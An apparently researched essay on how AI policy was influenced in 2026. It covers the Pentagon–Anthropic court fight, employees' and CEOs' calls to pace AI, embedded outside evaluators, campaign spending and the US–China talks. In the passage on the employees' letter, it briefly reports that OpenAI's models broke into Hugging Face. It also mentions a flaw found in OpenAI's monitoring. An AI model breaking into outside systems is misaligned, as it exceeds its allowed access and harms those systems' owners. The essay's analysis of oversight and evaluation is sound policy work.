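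The appeal court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under the other law. On 25 September, it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

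The courts also focused on different risks. Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once the military has it. The majority in Washington worried about restrictions that Anthropic might train into a model before delivering it. The Pentagon's tests should catch many of these restrictions, but could miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual situation.

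After the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

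Anthropic kept its two limits, but the pressure moved business towards suppliers whose terms the Pentagon preferred. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Dario Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". A developer that insists on stricter limits than the law requires can therefore lose a contract without making military use of AI any safer.

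The government's own needs weakened the ban. In April, while the measures were blocked in California, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it offered for cyber defence. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

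## How do others influence the actors who hold the levers?

Most people with views on AI can influence how it is governed only by informing, persuading, paying or pressuring someone who can pass a statute, refuse a chip licence or cancel a model's release. *Advanced AI Governance* calls these methods pathways to influence and groups them by whom they reach. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how the methods work.

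| Whom it reaches | What people do | What they need | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Lobby legislators, advise ministers, supply technical facts, spread an analogy | Contacts, expertise, a draft that is ready when officials want one | Statutes, orders, budgets, treaty positions |
| Courts | Publish legal arguments, clarify the ordinary meaning of terms, train judges | Legal scholars and a suitable case | How existing law applies to AI |
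| Developers | Regulate them, write caution into the company charter, organise staff, put warnings in writing | Legal authority, or employees who are hard to replace | Releases, safety work, contracts |
| Researchers | Publish guidelines and reporting templates, stigmatise a practice | Respect in the field, support from conferences | What researchers test and publish |
| Civil society | Persuade a well-known organisation to adopt the issue | A credible case, personal ties | Which campaigns exist |
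| International bodies | Supply scientific evidence, or change a member state's policy first | Recognised experts, access to delegations | Treaties and shared norms |
| Standards bodies | Join the committees and write drafts | Staff time, often for years | Technical requirements |
| AI systems | Design them to obey the law | A developer's cooperation, legal rules in a testable form | What a system does, whatever its user asks |

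Some of these pathways are slower than others. A scholar with a good argument about AI and product liability has to wait for someone to sue, and the case may settle before an appeal court rules. An employee's written warning can work faster. Maas notes that it makes a company more cautious, because a court is more likely to hold the company liable for a danger that its own staff documented.

The last row doesn't fit Maas's definition of a pathway, which is supposed to affect a key actor's decisions. Training an AI agent to refuse illegal instructions doesn't change any official's or director's mind. It is closer to a technical safety method, and someone still has to get the developer to use it. It also depends on the law being clear enough to follow. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over surveillance that might have been lawful, so a model that obeyed the law would not have settled their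 dispute.

Maas's "assets" for pursuing these pathways include policy proposals, research findings, networks of advocates, and ideas or narratives. He leaves out money and votes, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

### Maps that follow the process

Older guides to the field organise influence differently. *A Map to Navigate AI Governance*, which Maas cites, describes 17 activities, from broad strategy research to evaluating policies already in force, and links them in three routes. On the first, research becomes a recommendation that lobbyists take to lawmakers. Agencies and standards bodies then add detail, and company lawyers turn the result into instructions for engineers. On the second, companies agree on a norm among themselves. The third begins inside one company, when staff or investors push for a change.

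This map shows how many people handle a proposal before it affects a model. If a proposal had an 80 per cent chance of passing through each of six steps intact, it would pass through all six intact only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Maas's list helps a campaigner choose whom to approach but gives little idea of what happens after the first meeting.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whose scheme Maas also summarises, reduced the choice to three options: become a decision-maker or get close to one, spread good ideas that decision-makers will pick up, or develop such ideas and make them credible. None of these schemes includes an estimate of how well any pathway works.

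### Would it have happened anyway?

Campaigners like to take credit for decisions that follow their campaigns. Suppose a decision has a chance p₀ of happening without a campaign and p₁ with it, and that the campaign never puts anyone off. Among the cases in which the decision happens, the campaign made the difference in a share of

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If a campaign raises the chance of a decision from 60 to 80 per cent, it deserves the credit in only one out of four cases where that decision is made. Nobody knows these numbers for a real decision, but it helps to know what the decision-maker planned beforehand, whether the decision copies a distinctive detail of the campaign's proposal, and what else happened at the time.

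*Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of a *Mission: Impossible* film that deepened President Biden's worries about AI before he signed his 2023 executive order. The White House had already collected safety promises from leading developers by the time he signed, so some kind of order was probably coming anyway, though the film may have added urgency.

Experiments can answer the question better. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the message contained a story, expert information or neither, and recorded who followed the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information each raised engagement by roughly 30 per cent. This suggests that a story can get a legislator's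 attention as effectively as expert information can, though following a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill.

### The employees' letter

In the week of 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research.

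The signatories' main resource was inside knowledge. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at a rival, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Engineers who worry privately may say nothing because they fear they are alone, but they can see from a thousand names that colleagues at other companies share the worry.

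The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked only for the means to slow down later, although news reports described it as a call to slow down. Its wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* counted 1,293 signatures soon afterwards, including Dario Amodei's. The wording also made it easy for the companies to agree, since the letter asked the government to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, but their statements promised no change in their own work.

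OpenAI did pause some training in August, but the company linked that decision to the break-in. Sam Altman also cited the break-in when he said on 28 July that developers might have to pace AI. There is little sign that the letter influenced the government either. Altman was already due to meet White House officials that week, and a 60-day deadline in President Trump's June executive order on AI was about to expire. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown.

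The letter may have had more influence on how people talked. Amodei used its phrase in the title of his September essay, and Altman used it in his reply. But Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed the letter, so the phrase may simply have been circulating among the same people.

A smaller case is better evidence of what staff can do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation, and planned to give another $25 million. After the group helped defeat a pro-regulation candidate in June, he dropped the second donation amid strong opposition from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He reversed a known plan, and he couldn't easily have replaced the employees who objected. The public's growing dislike of AI money may also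 have influenced him.

### An essay and a matching pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

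OpenAI might have given evaluators access even without Amodei's essay. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its systems earlier in the year, and Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, which called for outside auditors or evaluators. The essay probably affected the timing and wording of Altman's pledge, because within hours he adopted Amodei's unusual standard of employee-like access.

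The companies' later actions are a better test. In mid-October, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. The next day Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work there, and cited the essay and the accord. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

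A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR's bargaining and the prospect of bad publicity may both have helped. A company that has publicly promised independent scrutiny looks bad if it insists on approving the results, so the promise can give outsiders some power over it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside the company for four months, but they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI credited the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. This suggests that the accord had more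 lasting influence on OpenAI than its rival's essay, or at least that OpenAI preferred to be judged by the accord, the looser promise.

Amodei then turned to legislators, proposing principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

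### Experts and companies in California

Influence is easier to trace in the case of California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In July Senator Scott Wiener added disclosure and reporting duties to SB 53, which until then had mainly covered whistleblowers and public computing. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

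The sequence is good evidence that the experts influenced the law. The governor had asked for their advice, and the new duties matched their recommendations. But he had chosen the experts after rejecting a bill that would have imposed liability, so he may have expected advice he could accept.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, after legislators had written most of it, so the endorsement can't explain the July amendments. It may have made a second veto less likely by showing that at least one leading developer accepted the rules. The company also backed New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois, according to The Decoder. By June 2026 Amodei considered transparency laws insufficient and wanted a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. A company's support for a bill therefore doesn't show that the company got everything it wanted or that it won't ask for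 more later.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political funding groups spent money in the 2026 congressional elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

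NDTV Profit found that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence that it was more effective, because it spread its money more widely and backed many candidates in safe seats.

The cryptocurrency industry's main funding group, Fairshake, shows how misleading such a comparison can be. It claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races and found that the group won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group whose money had no effect at all could expect to win the 74 and about half of the 18, or

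(74 + 9) / 92 ≈ 90 per cent.

A high success rate is therefore almost no evidence of influence over voters.

The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI law, lost. Public First spent about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, so the side with more AI money lost. Many people credited Leading the Future with the result, but the spending totals don't show how Bores would have done without the money.

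Sledge analysed federal election records and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. By late October only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The campaign-finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

It is hard to say how many seats AI decided in the 2026 midterms, because voters had other reasons to be angry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats win key races. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that several winning candidates campaigned against data centres, but also that a national swing carried Democrats to victory in unlikely places.

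Even a winning candidate may not do what donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Donations may have more effect on access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the request revealed that the people attending were donors, members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet them. The experiment didn't concern AI or measure votes, but a lobbyist can use a meeting to suggest an amendment that few voters will hear about.

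Access is most useful to those who want to stop a bill. A bill must pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can still veto it, so an opponent has to win at only one stage. Leading the Future may therefore get what it wants from Congress even after a bad election.

### Broadband money and state laws

Governments also use pathways to influence other governments. Under the executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, states whose AI laws the Commerce Department considered onerous were to lose the broadband money they had left after paying to build networks. The order also asked other agencies to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.

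Conditions on money can be very effective. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had raised its age limit. The Supreme Court upheld that condition in 1987. But Congress wrote that condition itself, whereas the president added the AI condition to a programme that Congress had created for another purpose. A state could cite this difference in court, along with the Senate's vote in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws that was tied to broadband money.

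The states have reacted differently. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December and California kept SB 53, so the threat didn't stop the two states with the most important laws for frontier developers. Colorado weakened its AI act, but some retreat was likely even without the order, because the state had already postponed the act in August 2025 and its governor had expressed doubts when he signed the original in 2024.

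Utah is the strongest case for federal influence, because its bill died after the White House wrote to oppose it. But the letter was a direct appeal from a Republican administration to Republican legislators, so the bill's failure doesn't show that they were worried about losing broadband money.

### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Chinese officials called the latter simply an AI dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

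The two governments had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries therefore had an interest in such talks well before the employees' letter asked for an international effort in July. Amodei then called for global coordination on 12 September, and he and Altman briefed the UN Security Council two days before the announcement. The timing alone does not show that the AI companies brought about the announcement.

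The content of the agreement also suggests that the summer's break-ins influenced it more than the letter or the essay did. An incident channel helps two rivals avoid misreading an accident as an attack, a risk that the break-ins had made more obvious. The letter requested a slowdown in AI development, which an incident channel isn't designed to achieve. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

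The essay may even have made cooperation harder. Amodei wanted both tighter controls on chip sales to China and coordination with China. China's *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Scientists may be better placed than companies to influence both governments. *Advanced AI Governance* points to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons unofficially. Many researchers have proposed a permanent body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a shared account of the evidence without telling them what to do. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, records two objections. The first is that the climate panel followed nearly two decades of international scientific assessments. The second is that climate scientists can collect much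 of their own data, while AI researchers often depend on companies for access. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 will also have to deal with this dependence.

### When the regulated do the influencing

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine control of information. These counts reflect what a small group of experts worried about and don't measure how often capture occurs. Other groups, such as safety charities, use most of the same methods, though few charities can fund a university department or decide who sees a model's test results.

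Regulatory capture is hard to recognise from a company's position alone. Leading the Future's donors want lighter rules, which would save their companies money, while Anthropic wants stricter ones, which could burden competitors more than itself. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, and some readers took his September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale. He replies that Anthropic has tried to spare small companies, for example by supporting laws that apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether these thresholds protect them. How the laws affect companies would be better evidence of capture than either side's motives.

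Defenders of industry influence usually argue that regulators need what companies know. METR and Redwood could find the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring only because the company gave them access, and a legislator who never spoke to engineers might write a rule that nobody could follow. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. These are good reasons to give regulators and evaluators confidential access, but such access doesn't require companies to choose the evaluators, pay them or approve their reports.

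AI developers often pay the evaluators who assess them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for an evaluation by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. A public agency could avoid much of this conflict of interest by charging all large developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

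Outside reviewers' influence also depends on whether they can publish freely. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR doesn't, and it can publicly object to redactions. Legislators will probably hear about any criticism METR makes of Anthropic, but if SecureBio publishes nothing, they won't know whether it found no problems or Anthropic withheld approval.
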